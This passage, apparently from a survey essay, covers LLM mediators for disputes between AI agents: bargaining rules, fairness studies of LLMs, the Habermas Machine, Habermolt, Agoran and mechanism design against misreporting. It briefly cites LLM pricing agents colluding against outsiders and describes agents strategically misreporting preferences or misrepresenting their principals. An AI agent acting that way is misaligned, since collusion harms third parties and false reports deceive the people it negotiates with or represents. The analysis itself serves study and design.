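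Two recent papers object to both rules. Suppose the only thing to divide is an engineer who can work for only one team. A fair coin toss then gives each party 50 points on average, and both rules rank it above giving the engineer to A or to B. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that a rational arbitrator would toss a coin only if it were indifferent between the two results, but the Nash rule selects neither of them. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) proves that neither rule is consistent with any ranking of outcomes that meets the paper's condition of rationality. This seems a serious defect in an arbitrator who must justify each ruling on its merits, but a smaller one in a mediator that can only propose. Two principals may have good reason to accept a fair toss, and Nash explicitly allowed for such bargains.

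A more practical limitation is that all these rules use only scores. As Kıbrıs notes, they give the same answer for two negotiations with the same possible scores and the same fallbacks, even if the negotiations differ in other ways. If the company promised A's team the weekends last quarter, the promise affects the result only if somebody encodes it as a weight, a fallback or a hard constraint.

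### Which rule LLMs apply

An LLM mediator that is given no rule for choosing a compromise will still apply some idea of fairness. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro to divide indivisible goods among people whose preferences the models knew. Like a mediator, the models had no stake in the result. They answered each problem 100 times, and the researchers compared their answers with those of human subjects.

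People often chose the division that made the scores most equal. The models rarely did so unless that division had another advantage. They more often returned *envy-free* divisions, in which nobody would rather have someone else's share. Claude's answers were envy-free 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people. Without an instruction to be fair, the models tended to maximise the total score.

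Envy-freeness would hardly narrow the choice in the running example. When two parties divide everything between them, it only requires each to score at least 50. The deals under all three rules meet this requirement (with a fallback of zero), and so does the wasteful even split.

The models also changed their standard with the task. When Hosseini and Khanna gave them a menu of divisions and asked for the fairest, GPT-4o and Claude consistently chose the most equal one. That can be a bad choice when the goods can't be split. In one of the paper's examples, one person values three goods at 45, 20 and 35, and another values them at 35, 40 and 25. The division with the largest total gives them 80 and 40, and the one that is best for the worse-off person gives them 45 and 65. They can get equal value only by throwing one good away and taking 35 each, and both would prefer the division that gives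 them 45 and 65.

These models date from 2024, and research on newer ones suggests they favour equality more often, though in a different setting. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) gave 11 models medical dilemmas in which principles such as justice and patient benefit conflicted. All of them favoured justice, with win rates from 57% for Qwen3-14B to 70% for DeepSeek-V3. When they chose justice, they more often meant distributing resources equally than according to need. Such a model might propose splitting every issue in half and miss the 30 points of joint gains.

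The parties' agents also judge fairness. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) told models up to GPT-5.6 Terra that they were one of four people dividing ten items, and compared their judgments with those of 150 human participants. The models were stricter than people about which shares they accepted as fair. The wording of the question also mattered. When three open models that could see everyone's share were asked whether their own was acceptable, they compared it in their reasoning with a quarter of the total value or considered whether they envied anyone. When asked whether they wanted to swap, they thought about their own payoff. An agent might therefore accept or reject the same proposal depending on how the mediator words the question.

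A benchmark's scoring formula can also build in a rule for choosing a compromise. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) has an LLM assign tasks to smaller LLMs and scores it by multiplying the return on those tasks by one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. For the two parties' scores in the running example, the same formula equals the total minus half the gap and selects (62.9, 62.9). A high score on such a benchmark is a reason to choose a model only for someone who wants that trade-off between total and equality.

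Since the models' standards vary this much, it seems safer for the operator to choose the rule and let ordinary code do the calculation. That leaves the LLM to learn the parties' preferences and explain the proposal.

### How an agreement can still fail

Maximizing the number of agreements is a poor goal for a mediator. If both parties in the running example get zero without a deal, they should accept the even split, the (50, 80) deal, and the (50, 20) deal that results when the mediator mixes up the parties. The agreement rate is 100% in each case, but the total value ranges from 70 to 130. The agents that Li and colleagues studied also agreed nearly every time but missed much of the available value.

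Such a mediator also favours whichever party is harder to please. If A accepts any score above zero, while B becomes more likely to accept as its score rises, the mediator gets the most agreements by giving B almost everything. Sometimes the parties should not agree at all. If B could get 75 points elsewhere and A could get 60, no deal is good enough for both, because A can get at most 53.75 once B has its 75. A mediator that still gets them to sign makes at least one of them worse off.

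An agreement can satisfy both agents and still be bad for a principal. Suppose A's team values the three issues at 25, 25 and 50, but its agent misunderstood the instructions and honestly reports 50, 30 and 20. The mediator proposes a deal that appears to be worth (50, 80), and both agents accept. A's team gets 25 points, half of what an even split would have given it. Agent A would confirm the wrong weights if asked, so somebody has to check them with the team.

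In the results from Han and colleagues, the models agreed with the individual human they were paired with on whether a share was fair or acceptable in 55% to 67% of cases, and GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 60.9%. A properly briefed agent might do better, since these models knew nothing about that person's views, and people also disagreed among themselves. But even for a well-briefed agent, it would matter that some people accepted swaps that left them worse off but helped someone else, while the models almost never did. B's agent may therefore reject a proposal to give up some weekday time to help colleagues with a deadline, even if B's team would gladly accept it.

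The parties can also reach an agreement that harms someone else. Suppose A and B can each gain 10 points by running jobs overnight on machines that a third team, C, needs for its morning reports, and C loses 60 points as a result. The sum, the product and the equal gains of A and B all go up despite C's loss, because none of them includes C's score. If all three teams belong to one company, the director can include C in the calculation, but if they belong to separate companies, nobody in the negotiation has a reason to do so.

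Two competing sellers are a more worrying case, because their joint gains may come from raising prices together. Hosseini and Khanna cite research in which LLM pricing agents colluded to their own benefit in markets with few sellers. Those agents had no mediator, and there seems to be little direct evidence on how mediators behave here. But a mediator that is good at finding joint gains may well find this one too, so its operator should forbid deals that depend on harming outsiders.

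Including C in the negotiation protects it but makes it harder to choose a rule. Rachmilevitch (2023) shows that with three parties, the Nash deal no longer has to lie between the sum and equal-gain deals. Suppose the parties divide a single resource worth 100 points to A, 90 to B and 9 to C, with a fallback of zero for everyone. The sum rule gives all of it to A. The equal-gain rule gives each party 7.6 points. The Nash rule gives each a third of the resource, which is worth 33.3 points to A, 30 to B and 3 to C. A does best under the sum rule, B under the Nash rule and C under the equal-gain rule.

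## Proposing and revising a compromise in natural language

A rule such as the Nash product selects a pair of scores, but LLM agents negotiate in sentences and the agreement they sign is a text. A mediator can get from one to the other by working in a loop:

1. It asks each party to state its position in its own words.
2. It drafts several candidate agreements.
3. It predicts how each party would rate each draft, or asks them.
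4. It chooses one draft, using a rule that its operator set in advance.
5. It sends the draft to both parties for criticism.
6. It revises the draft and returns to the third step.
7. It stops when both parties accept, or after a fixed number of rounds.

Criticism of a proposal can reveal options that nobody had considered. Suppose the mediator proposes the weekend for A and everything else for B, which is worth (50, 80). A replies that it could also use the cluster on weekday nights, and B answers that its staff hardly use it after six. Neither had mentioned this because the mediator had asked about weekday time as a single issue. If A's 30 points for weekday time split into 20 for nights and 10 for days, and B's 40 split into 5 for nights and 35 for days, then giving A the nights yields (70, 75). This raises the total to 145, from a maximum of 130 when weekday time was a single issue.

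### One draft instead of an exchange of offers

Human mediators already use a simple form of this loop, called the *single-text procedure*. The mediator writes a single draft, both sides criticise it, and the mediator improves it. Normally, each side would defend its own offer and concede gradually.

Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003), in *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, automated the procedure for contracts whose clauses depend on each other, unlike those in the running example. Two programs that start from their ideal contracts and concede as little as possible each time reach an efficient deal when the clauses are independent, but in simulations with dependent clauses they reached only 94% of the optimum on average.

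The disputants in the single-text experiment were simple programs, not LLMs. A contract could include or omit each of 100 clauses, which allowed about 10³⁰ different contracts. The mediator started from a random contract, changed one clause at a time and asked both agents to accept or reject the result. If either agent rejected it, the mediator went back to the last contract that both had accepted.

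Some of the agents were "hill-climbers", which accepted a change only if it raised their own score. Others were "annealers", which sometimes accepted a loss that could lead to something better later. An annealer accepts a loss of Δ*U* with probability e^(−Δ*U*/*T*), where *T* is a "temperature" that falls as the talks go on. It accepts a 10-point loss 37% of the time at a temperature of 10, and less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 2. The table shows the results as percentages of the optimum.

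| Pair of agents | Total value | Value for each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Two hill-climbers | 86% | 73% and 74% |
| Two annealers | 98% | 84% and 84% |
| One of each | 86% | 99% for the hill-climber, 51% for the annealer |

Two annealers do better than two hill-climbers, but a selfish agent does better as a hill-climber whatever the other agent does. Klein and colleagues therefore let the agents stay selfish and made the mediator the annealer, so it sometimes kept working from a contract the agents had rejected. This worked well only once the agents marked their votes as strong or weak. The mediator counted strong acceptances as 1, weak acceptances as 0, weak rejections as −1 and strong rejections as −2, and adopted any change whose votes summed to at least zero. The final contracts averaged about 99% of the optimal total.

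The running example shows why the strength of a vote matters. Suppose the mediator starts from the even split, proposes moving half of one issue at a time, and asks for a strong vote whenever at least 20 points are at stake. If selfish agents could vote only yes or no, the outcome would stay at (50, 50), because one party would lose points in every such move. With vote strengths, B's half of the weekend can go to A, since A gains 25 points (a strong acceptance) and B loses 10 (a weak rejection), and the votes sum to zero. A's halves of the weekday time and the engineer go to B in the same way. The opposite moves all score −2. The mediator reaches (50, 80) without learning the weights either party gives to the issues.

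It is also easy to cheat. If B marks all its votes as strong, it keeps its half of the weekend and still receives everything else, for an outcome of (25, 90). In the simulations, an exaggerating agent got 93% of its optimum and its honest partner got 66%, while two honest agents got 84% each. Honesty became the better strategy when the mediator counted how often each agent had overruled the other and let neither get more than three ahead.

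The procedure needs little language. *Nonlinear Negotiation Approaches for Complex-Network Optimization* (2019) applies it to Wi-Fi, where the "text" is a list of radio channels for the access points and the agents only vote on it. But votes don't include reasons, so repeated voting on the three original issues would not have revealed that B doesn't need the cluster at night.

### The Habermas Machine

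The best-documented mediator that works with free text is the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested it with people rather than LLM agents. More than 5,700 adults in the UK discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They were looking for a statement that the whole group could endorse, rather than a way to divide something.

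Each member of a group, typically of five, privately wrote a short opinion. A generative model then drafted many candidate statements, and a reward model predicted from each person's opinion how that person would rank them. The system combined these predicted rankings using a voting rule that keeps near-identical drafts from splitting the vote. The participants themselves then ranked the resulting statements and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system drafted revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the criticisms, and the group ranked again.

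Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, further trained on data from earlier groups. The generative model learned from statements that people had rated highly, and the reward model learned from how people ranked statements.

Tessler and colleagues compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six, with one member of each group picked at random to mediate. The human mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they were not professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. Human mediators had no critique round, so the result shows that the machine was somewhat better at writing a first draft, but it is little evidence of who would be better at running a whole mediation.

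After the critique round, participants in three further sets of groups preferred the revised statement to the initial one in 64% to 68% of cases. To test whether people simply liked a text better after working on it, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but only some of the revised statements used them. The groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms.

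These results are two years old and come from models far weaker than today's. Several of the same researchers returned to the system in January 2026 in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026). They point out that the simulated election did more than any other part to produce statements that groups endorsed. They see the main opportunity in speed and scale, since the machine needs seconds where a human mediator needs minutes, and they suggest that one could build a similar system by prompting ordinary chatbots. They also report that the statements reflected majority and minority opinions in proportion to their numbers after the first round, but gave minority opinions more than their share of weight after the critique round.

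The election would not work well in a dispute between two agents. Suppose the candidates are the even split, (57.5, 70) and (50, 80). Both parties prefer (57.5, 70) to the even split, so the vote eliminates the even split. But A prefers (57.5, 70) to (50, 80) and B prefers the reverse, so those two tie. With two voters, an election can eliminate drafts that are worse for both, but it can't choose among efficient ones. To choose among those, the mediator has to predict scores as well as rankings and apply one of the rules for choosing a compromise.

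Some critics object to the system's aim. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) reports Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said deliberation should be steered towards consensus. People deliberate partly to understand each other's reasons, and a text that everyone approves can leave a conflict of values unresolved. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, similarly calls for AI to strengthen the human and relational side of deliberation.

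This objection is weaker when two agents divide a GPU cluster, because their principals want a workable schedule and may not care whether the agents understand each other. But one part of it still applies, which is Zaghouani's argument that endorsement is not enough and that participants must be able to trace and contest how a text represents them. One proposed check is to regenerate a clause without a given contribution and see whether the clause changes. A's team could use this to find out which of its agent's statements led to a clause it dislikes. The mediator should let each side trace only its own statements, because otherwise B could use the same check to learn what A said in confidence.

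### Agents in place of the participants

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) used LLMs to do part of the participants' work in the Habermas Machine's mediation process. Each participant still wrote their own opinion, but an LLM "digital representative" criticized the mediator's draft on their behalf. They trained versions of Chinchilla with 1 billion and 30 billion parameters on data from 1,332 discussions, and tested them on people and questions not in the training data.

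By the paper's definition, a representative is good if the mediator reaches an outcome worth as much to the person it stands for as if that person had taken part, even if the representative uses different words. The researchers estimated this worth with a separate model that predicts how strongly someone would agree with a statement. Predicted agreement fell significantly when untrained models wrote the criticisms, but fell little or not at all when trained models did, even when they replaced every member of the group.

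No human rated these final statements. In one of the paper's examples, a participant accepted some kind of wealth tax but worried that a severe one would drive rich people out of the country. As the participant's representative, the large model kept this warning, but the small trained model left it out and wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well.

Such a failure may be hard to notice in a group. When Jarrett and colleagues replaced only one person's criticism with a model's, the outcome changed fairly little even if the model was untrained, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outlying criticisms. In a dispute between two agents, each criticism is half of what the mediator receives, so a representative that forgets its principal's main worry could do much more harm. Jarrett and colleagues intend their representatives for simulations and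 do not recommend using them to replace people in real decisions.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, May 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where agents take part in discussions while their users are away. An agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. It then joins discussions, writes an opinion on the user's behalf and ranks the candidate statements. Any agent can add a statement if it thinks an important position is missing, so there is no central drafter. The site combines the rankings by the Schulze method, a voting rule that compares the statements in pairs, and recalculates the winner whenever something changes. By the time of the paper, the site had hosted 140 discussions with 159 agents.

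The agents' opinions were suspiciously alike. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion, on a standard measure with a maximum of 1. The average was 0.649 when the agent had first interviewed its user on the topic. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. An agent that knows little about what its principal wants on an issue may default to the model's usual answer, and two such agents could quickly agree on something neither principal wants.

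Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email points them to an action that might misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site's own system and had submitted an opinion, only 8 revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the lack of revisions is weak evidence of that. In a dispute over resources, requiring a principal's approval before an important agreement takes effect would be safer than relying on corrections afterwards.

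Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement in ten discussions. Two LLM judges decided which statements better represented each user and rated how actionable they were on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges found the site's own method the most representative, but rated its actionability at only 2.2 and 1.5. They gave a single LLM call with an instruction to be specific 3.9 and 2.9. They disagreed about how well the single call represented the users. One judge preferred it to a plain LLM summary in 26% of comparisons, and the other in 87%.

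Vagueness is a worse fault in a contract than in a political statement. Agents A and B might both endorse "fair access to the cluster for both teams", but their teams would soon be arguing again. A mediator between LLM agents should therefore check that a draft specifies who gets what and when, and reject it if it doesn't, before asking the parties how much they like it.

### An optimiser that makes the offers

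In *Agoran*, Chatzistefanidis, Nikaein and colleagues (2025) describe a prototype for mobile networks that leaves the search for compromises to conventional software. They tested it on a small 5G network with three customers: an airport lounge that streamed video, a factory that controlled robots, and an operator of city sensors. An LLM agent represented each customer, and a mediator agent represented the network.

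The customers state their wishes in plain language, along with limits on speed, delay, cost and energy. An evolutionary algorithm then searches for good allocations, each described by 12 numbers that give each customer's share of bandwidth, computing, transmission power and storage. It starts with 60 candidates, recombines and alters the better ones for 80 generations, and discards those that break a customer's limits. Usually 20 to 40 allocations remain, and the system offers the agents three that differ from their neighbours. Each agent picks one and gives its reasons, and the mediator recommends one of the three. The loop ends when everyone accepts the same offer.

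Agoran also gives each agent a trust score. The agent's explanations count for 85% of it, mostly for whether their numbers are correct. The other 15% depends equally on whether the agent chose a valid offer, how close the offer is to an efficient one, and whether it matches the mediator's recommendation. An agent that disagrees with the mediator therefore loses 5% of the maximum score. The penalty is small, but it makes little sense when the parties are supposed to be free to refuse. If A turns down (50, 80) because it gains nothing over the even split, it has understood its own interests and should not lose points for refusing.

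In all four phases of the demonstration, the agents agreed within one round of the mediator's first response. When the lounge and the factory swapped needs, the network raised the factory's data rate from 35 to 58 megabits per second and cut the lounge's delay from 5.7 to 1.5 milliseconds. Over the whole run, the network used 8.3% less radio capacity than under a fixed allocation.

A fixed allocation is a weak baseline, though. The obvious comparison is with the same optimiser choosing an offer by a simple rule, without LLM agents, but Chatzistefanidis and colleagues do not report it. In the first phase, the agents had little to decide. All three offers gave the same total data rate and the same total delay, and each customer's data rate differed by less than one megabit per second between offers. The agents settled on the second offer, which used the least energy, as the network's owner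 had asked. On the rounded totals, the third offer was worse than the second on cost and energy and no better on anything else.

The optimiser also optimised for efficiency in the network's totals rather than efficiency for the customers. It treats a saving of one euro as equally good whoever receives it. In the running example, an optimiser that used only the total number of GPU hours in use would rate giving A the weekend the same as giving it to B, so it would not identify the trade. A mediator's solver needs the parties' own scores as its objectives.

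### What to give the LLM and what to give the solver

An LLM is well suited to turning "get us the weekends if you can" into a rough preference, noticing that "weekday time" covers two different things, and writing a clause that both teams understand. However, it is poor at searching through many combinations. The GPT-5.1 agents that traded ten resources fell well short of the maximum even when they knew each other's exact values. With additive scores, ordinary code would find that maximum immediately.

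A solver can start without knowing all the agents' preferences. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator that questions the agents step by step while an algorithm searches for deals that benefit both. An LLM could phrase the questions and read the answers. If the algorithm needs to know whether A would give up the engineer in exchange for the weekday nights, the LLM can ask A directly, so A never has to state a weight for either.

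In the running example, the LLM and the solver would take turns. The LLM reads both parties' messages, estimates their weights, and lists their hard constraints. The solver applies the chosen rule and returns a division, which the LLM writes up as a draft. When B objects that it hardly uses the cluster after six, the LLM splits weekday time into two issues and asks each side how much it values the nights. The solver then runs again. A comparison with an LLM working alone on the same disputes would be valuable, but Agoran's tests do not include one.

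Mediator agents do not yet settle disputes between companies' agents in daily business. Habermolt is open to the public, but its agents produce statements of opinion that bind nobody. Agoran's agents divide real resources, but only at a single test site with three devices.

The weak point of the design is the translation between words and numbers. If A writes that it "can't really spare" the engineer on Tuesdays, the LLM has to decide whether that is a hard constraint or a preference, and the solver will use that reading even if it is wrong. Errors can also occur when the LLM puts the solver's result back into words, for example if "all weekend GPU time" becomes "priority at weekends". One check that takes little compute is to have a second model read the draft, without seeing the solver's result, and work out what each party gets. If its numbers differ from the solver's, the draft should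 not go out.

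## Why false reports pay and what it costs to prevent them

The solver's only information about A and B comes from their own reports. If a party's report affects what the mediator proposes, that party may get a better outcome by slightly distorting it.

If the mediator asks both parties for their weights and applies the equal-gain rule with a fallback of zero, it does the same calculation as Adjusted Winner, a procedure that Brams and Taylor proposed for divorces and other disputes. *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes how the mediator first gives each issue to the party that reports the higher weight for it, then moves parts of the leading party's issues to the other party until the scores are equal. The mediator starts with the issue on which the ratio of the two weights is closest to 1, because moving that one wastes the least value.

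If both parties are honest, A starts with the weekend and B with the rest. The two parties' weights for weekday time are closer in proportion than their weights for the engineer, so the mediator moves weekday time to A until both have 62.9 points.

### Three misreports

Suppose only A misreports. It claims weights of 25 for the weekend, 45 for the weekday time and 30 for the engineer, while B reports 20, 40 and 40.

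1. A has the higher reported weight for the weekend and the weekday time, so it starts with both. It seems to have 70 points, and B has 40.
2. The weekday weights are the closest in proportion, so the mediator moves weekday time to B. If A keeps a share *x*, the reported scores are equal when 25 + 45*x* = 80 − 40*x*, which makes *x* 11/17, or about 65%.
3. The mediator believes that each party gets 54.1 points. B does, but A really gets 50 + 30 × 11/17 = 69.4.

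A still gets the whole weekend. But because A understated how much it values the weekend, it looks worse off than it is, and the mediator compensates it with weekday time.

Now suppose only B misreports, claiming 45, 32 and 23. A still starts with the weekend and B with the rest, but their reported scores are 50 and 55, a gap of only 5 points. To equalize them, the mediator moves a share *x* of the weekday time to A such that 50 + 30*x* = 55 − 32*x*, which makes *x* 5/62, or about 8%. A gets 52.4 points, and B, by its true values, gets 80 − 40 × 5/62 = 76.8.

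If both misreport, the mediator compares A's reported weights of 25, 45 and 30 with B's 45, 32 and 23. It gives the weekend to B and the rest to A, which reverses the good trade. A then leads 75 to 45 on the reported weights, so the mediator splits the engineer's hours, where the two parties' weights are closest in proportion. A keeps a share *y* of those hours such that 45 + 30*y* = 45 + 23(1 − *y*), so *y* is 23/53, or about 43%. Each party gets 58 points by the reported weights, but by the true weights A gets 30 + 20 × 23/53 = 38.7 and B gets 20 + 40 × 30/53 = 42.6. Both would have done better by splitting everything in half.

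| | B is honest | B misreports |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | (62.9, 62.9) | (52.4, 76.8) |
| A misreports | (69.4, 54.1) | (38.7, 42.6) |

Each party does best if it is the only one that misreports. A gains 6.6 points by misreporting if B is honest, but loses 13.7 if B misreports too. If A's only options were to report honestly or misreport, it should misreport only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is below about 32%. B has more to gain and less to lose, so its threshold is about 55%.

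An honest party always gets at least 50 points. The mediator's deal is efficient according to the reports and gives both parties equal reported scores, so neither reported score can be below the 50 that an even split would give. An honest party's reported score is its real score. If both parties misreport, the outcome is unstable because either could get more than 50 by switching to honesty.

The most effective lie is to report nearly the same weights as the other side. If B knows A's weights and copies them with tiny changes that leave the weekend with A, A gets very close to 50 points and B very close to 80. If A copies B instead, A gets nearly 72.5 points and B gets 50. Aziz and colleagues show that an honest report and a near-copy of it form an approximate *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can gain more than a tiny amount by changing only its own report. They also show that if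 one party may break ties in its own favour, every exact equilibrium is efficient and preserves at least three quarters of the total that honest reports would produce.

These reassuring results assume that the parties know each other's weights. A liar who knows the other side's weights takes points from that side but wastes little, while two liars who are guessing can destroy the joint gains, as in the bottom right of the table. Keeping the weights private makes copying harder but makes this joint loss more likely.

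Changing to the sum rule would make things worse. If B reported honestly, agent A could report 21, 41 and 38, narrowly outbid B on the first two issues, and get 80 points instead of the 50 it would get by reporting honestly. B would drop from 80 points to 40.

### Why a different conversation doesn't solve the problem

A mediator can't avoid this problem by having the agents talk, exchange offers or vote on drafts instead of asking them for numbers. By the *revelation principle*, for any equilibrium of any such procedure, there is another procedure in which the parties report their private information to a mediator, honesty is an equilibrium, and the outcomes are the same.

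*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) outlines the proof. The new mediator asks each party confidentially for the truth, works out what that party would have done in the old procedure, and does it on the party's behalf. If A could gain by lying to this mediator, A could also have gained in the old procedure by acting as if it had different weights. That would contradict the assumption that the parties' behavior in the old procedure was an equilibrium.

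If A would have shaded its weights in the old procedure, the new mediator shades them for it. A can now be honest, but the outcome is no better. The principle is useful mainly for proving limits. If no procedure with honest reports can reach a certain result in equilibrium, strategic agents cannot reach it by bargaining either.

The revelation principle doesn't guarantee that the parties will choose the honest equilibrium. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (Whitmeyer, 2026) gives an example in which two agents each know a private number, 0 or 1, and report a number to the designer. Each agent scores zero if both tell the truth or both lie, and −1 if only one of them lies, so both telling the truth and both lying are equilibria. The designer can remove the lying equilibrium by offering a third message that is always better for an agent than lying, but worse than the truth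 once nobody lies. A procedure that accepts only 0 or 1 as a report can't include such a message.

Whitmeyer proves that the revelation principle holds in every setting only for a designer who assumes that the agents will play the designer's favourite equilibrium. The designer must also know the probability the agents assign to each possible combination of private information. (If the designer can make unlimited payments, it can make honesty the only equilibrium with almost no loss to its own goal.) An operator who tests a mediator with one pair of honest agents therefore learns little about how other pairs will behave.

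### What is possible without payments

Suppose the mediator lets the parties choose among three packages: the equal-gain deal (62.9, 62.9), the Nash deal (55, 73.3) and the even split (50, 50). Each party ranks them, and a package gets two points for each first place and one for each second. The Nash deal wins any tie it is in.

A prefers the equal-gain deal and B prefers the Nash deal, and both rank the even split last. With honest rankings, the two better deals get three points each, and the Nash deal wins the tie. But if A falsely ranks the Nash deal last, below the even split, the Nash deal gets only two points and the equal-gain deal wins. If B also falsely ranks the equal-gain deal last, all three deals tie at two points, even though both parties prefer either of the other deals to the even split.

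The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem* shows that a better voting rule can't remove this weakness. As Albayaydh and Zhao summarise it, no reasonable non-dictatorial procedure over three or more alternatives can be *strategy-proof* in general. A procedure is strategy-proof if honesty is each party's best choice whatever the others report. A dictatorial procedure always picks one particular party's favourite, which gives that party no reason to lie but leaves the other party with no influence.

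The theorem applies only to procedures that must handle any ranking of the alternatives. A and B each prefer more of an issue to less, which makes some procedures that don't reward false reports possible. For example, before hearing from either party, the mediator could propose a single trade in which A takes the whole weekend and a quarter of the weekday time, and B takes the rest. If both accept, they get (57.5, 70), and if either refuses, they split everything in half. Neither can gain by misrepresenting its preference between these two outcomes.

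But the mediator has to choose the trade without knowing the weights, so a party may refuse it even though other trades could help both sides. The mediator also has to stop after one refusal, because if it comes back with a better offer, as in the loop of drafts and criticism, a party can refuse just to get more.

A mediator can sometimes use information instead of money to encourage honest reports. Dai and Merotto (2026), in *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?*, study a mediator that cannot use payments or verify reports. In their main example, competing firms report their private information and then receive private price recommendations. Each firm wants its rivals to charge more, so it has a reason to claim that demand for its own product is high. The mediator can counter this by revealing more about what rivals will do to firms that report low demand. This works only if the lowest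 possible demand is far enough below the average. If the private information is about costs instead, no such scheme can persuade firms to share anything useful.

### Paying for the harm to the other side

Now suppose A and B can make payments, and each preference point is worth $1,000 to its team. Under *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves* (VCG) payments, the mediator chooses the division with the highest reported total, and each party pays an amount equal to the loss its presence causes the other. Honest reporting is then each party's best choice, whatever the other reports.

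- The division is (50, 80), with the weekend for A and everything else for B.
- Without A, B would take everything and score 100. With A there, B scores 80, so A pays 20.
- Without B, A would score 100. With B there, A scores 50, so B pays 50.

After the payments, each party is left with 30 points.

A's result is now the true value of what it gets, plus B's reported value for what B gets, minus 100, which is B's reported value for everything. A can't change the 100, so its interest matches that of a mediator that maximises the total. If A reports 25, 45 and 30, it gets the weekend and the weekday time, worth 80 points to it. B's score then falls to 40, so A pays 60 and is left with only 20. If B reports 45, 32 and 23, neither the division nor B's payment changes.

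Honesty is expensive, though, because 70 of the 130 points of value the division creates, or $70,000, leave the pair. Each team ends up with 30 points, compared with 50 under a free even split. A director can accept this if the money goes to a central budget, because the company as a whole loses nothing, but two separate companies have no shared budget.

Refunding the payments in equal shares would undo the incentive to report honestly. With honest reports, A pays 20, B pays 50, and each gets back 35. If A instead reports 22, 39 and 39, the division and A's payment stay the same, but B's payment rises to 78. Each refund rises to 49, so A gains 14 points by lying. Giving the money to the mediator's operator is no better, because the operator would then profit when the parties appear to want the same things.

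Who pays and who receives depends on the fallback. Suppose each team is entitled to half of everything, so the fallback is (50, 50). A's participation now raises B's score from 50 to 80, so A should receive 30. B's participation leaves A at 50, so B neither pays nor receives. Each party ends up with 80 points, for a total of 160, but the division creates only 130, so an outside party has to add the other 30.

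A different scheme balances the budget. Each party receives a payment equal to the benefit its report is expected to bring the other party, which funds the payment. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with showing that such payments can produce an efficient result without a subsidy. Honesty is each party's best choice only if it expects the other to be honest. A party that knows its own preferences may also expect to do worse under the scheme than with no deal. A director can require two teams to take part anyway, but a mediator between separate companies can't force them to participate.

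### A buyer and a seller

The *Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem* shows that the problem of willing participation has no general solution. This is the 1983 result that Qian and colleagues cite in their work on bargaining. It concerns one seller, one buyer and one indivisible object, and it rests on these premises:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself, but not what it is worth to the other.
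- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere in a continuous range.
- The ranges overlap, so nobody knows in advance whether a trade would be worthwhile.
- Both sides care only about expected gains in money and the object, and have no aversion to risk.
- Participation is voluntary. No seller or buyer, whatever its value, should expect to lose by taking part.
- No outsider subsidises the trade.

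Under these premises, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more.

Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The buyer has the higher value half the time, and in those cases the gap averages 1/3. If every worthwhile trade took place, the expected gain would be 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in any procedure that meets the premises, the gap must average at least 1/2 over the trades that take place, so some trades with small gaps must be dropped. The best feasible procedure drops every trade with a gap below 1/4, which raises the average to exactly 1/2. A trade then happens with probability 9/32, so only 56% of the worthwhile trades remain. Because the dropped trades have the smallest gaps, the expected gain falls less, to 9/32 × 1/2 = 9/64, or about 84% of 1/6.

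In a simple bargaining game, both sides name a price at the same time, and they trade at the average if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer, they name 0.45 and 0.55 and trade at 0.50. If it is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2.

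By the revelation principle, a mediator can reproduce this with honest reports. It recommends a trade only if the reported gap is at least 1/4, at a price of (*s* + *b* + 1/2)/3. So it must sometimes withhold a deal that would help both sides. Like the mediator that must sometimes withdraw, it has to commit to this in advance. If the parties expect it to propose small-gap deals, they can exaggerate with less risk of losing the sale, and honest reporting is no longer in their interest.

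Full efficiency in this example requires an average subsidy of at least 1/6, which is the entire gain from trade. A fixed price needs no subsidy. If the mediator announces a price of 1/2 and lets each side accept or decline, each does best by answering honestly, whatever the other does. Trade happens a quarter of the time, with an average gap of 1/2 between the buyer's value and the seller's cost, so the expected gain is 1/8, or 75% of the maximum. In an annotated reading list, Wang (2022) describes a related result by McAfee that a fixed price can secure half of the maximum gains whenever the buyer's median value is above the seller's median cost. For a mediator that knows little about its parties, such a simple procedure seems worth the loss of nine percentage points.

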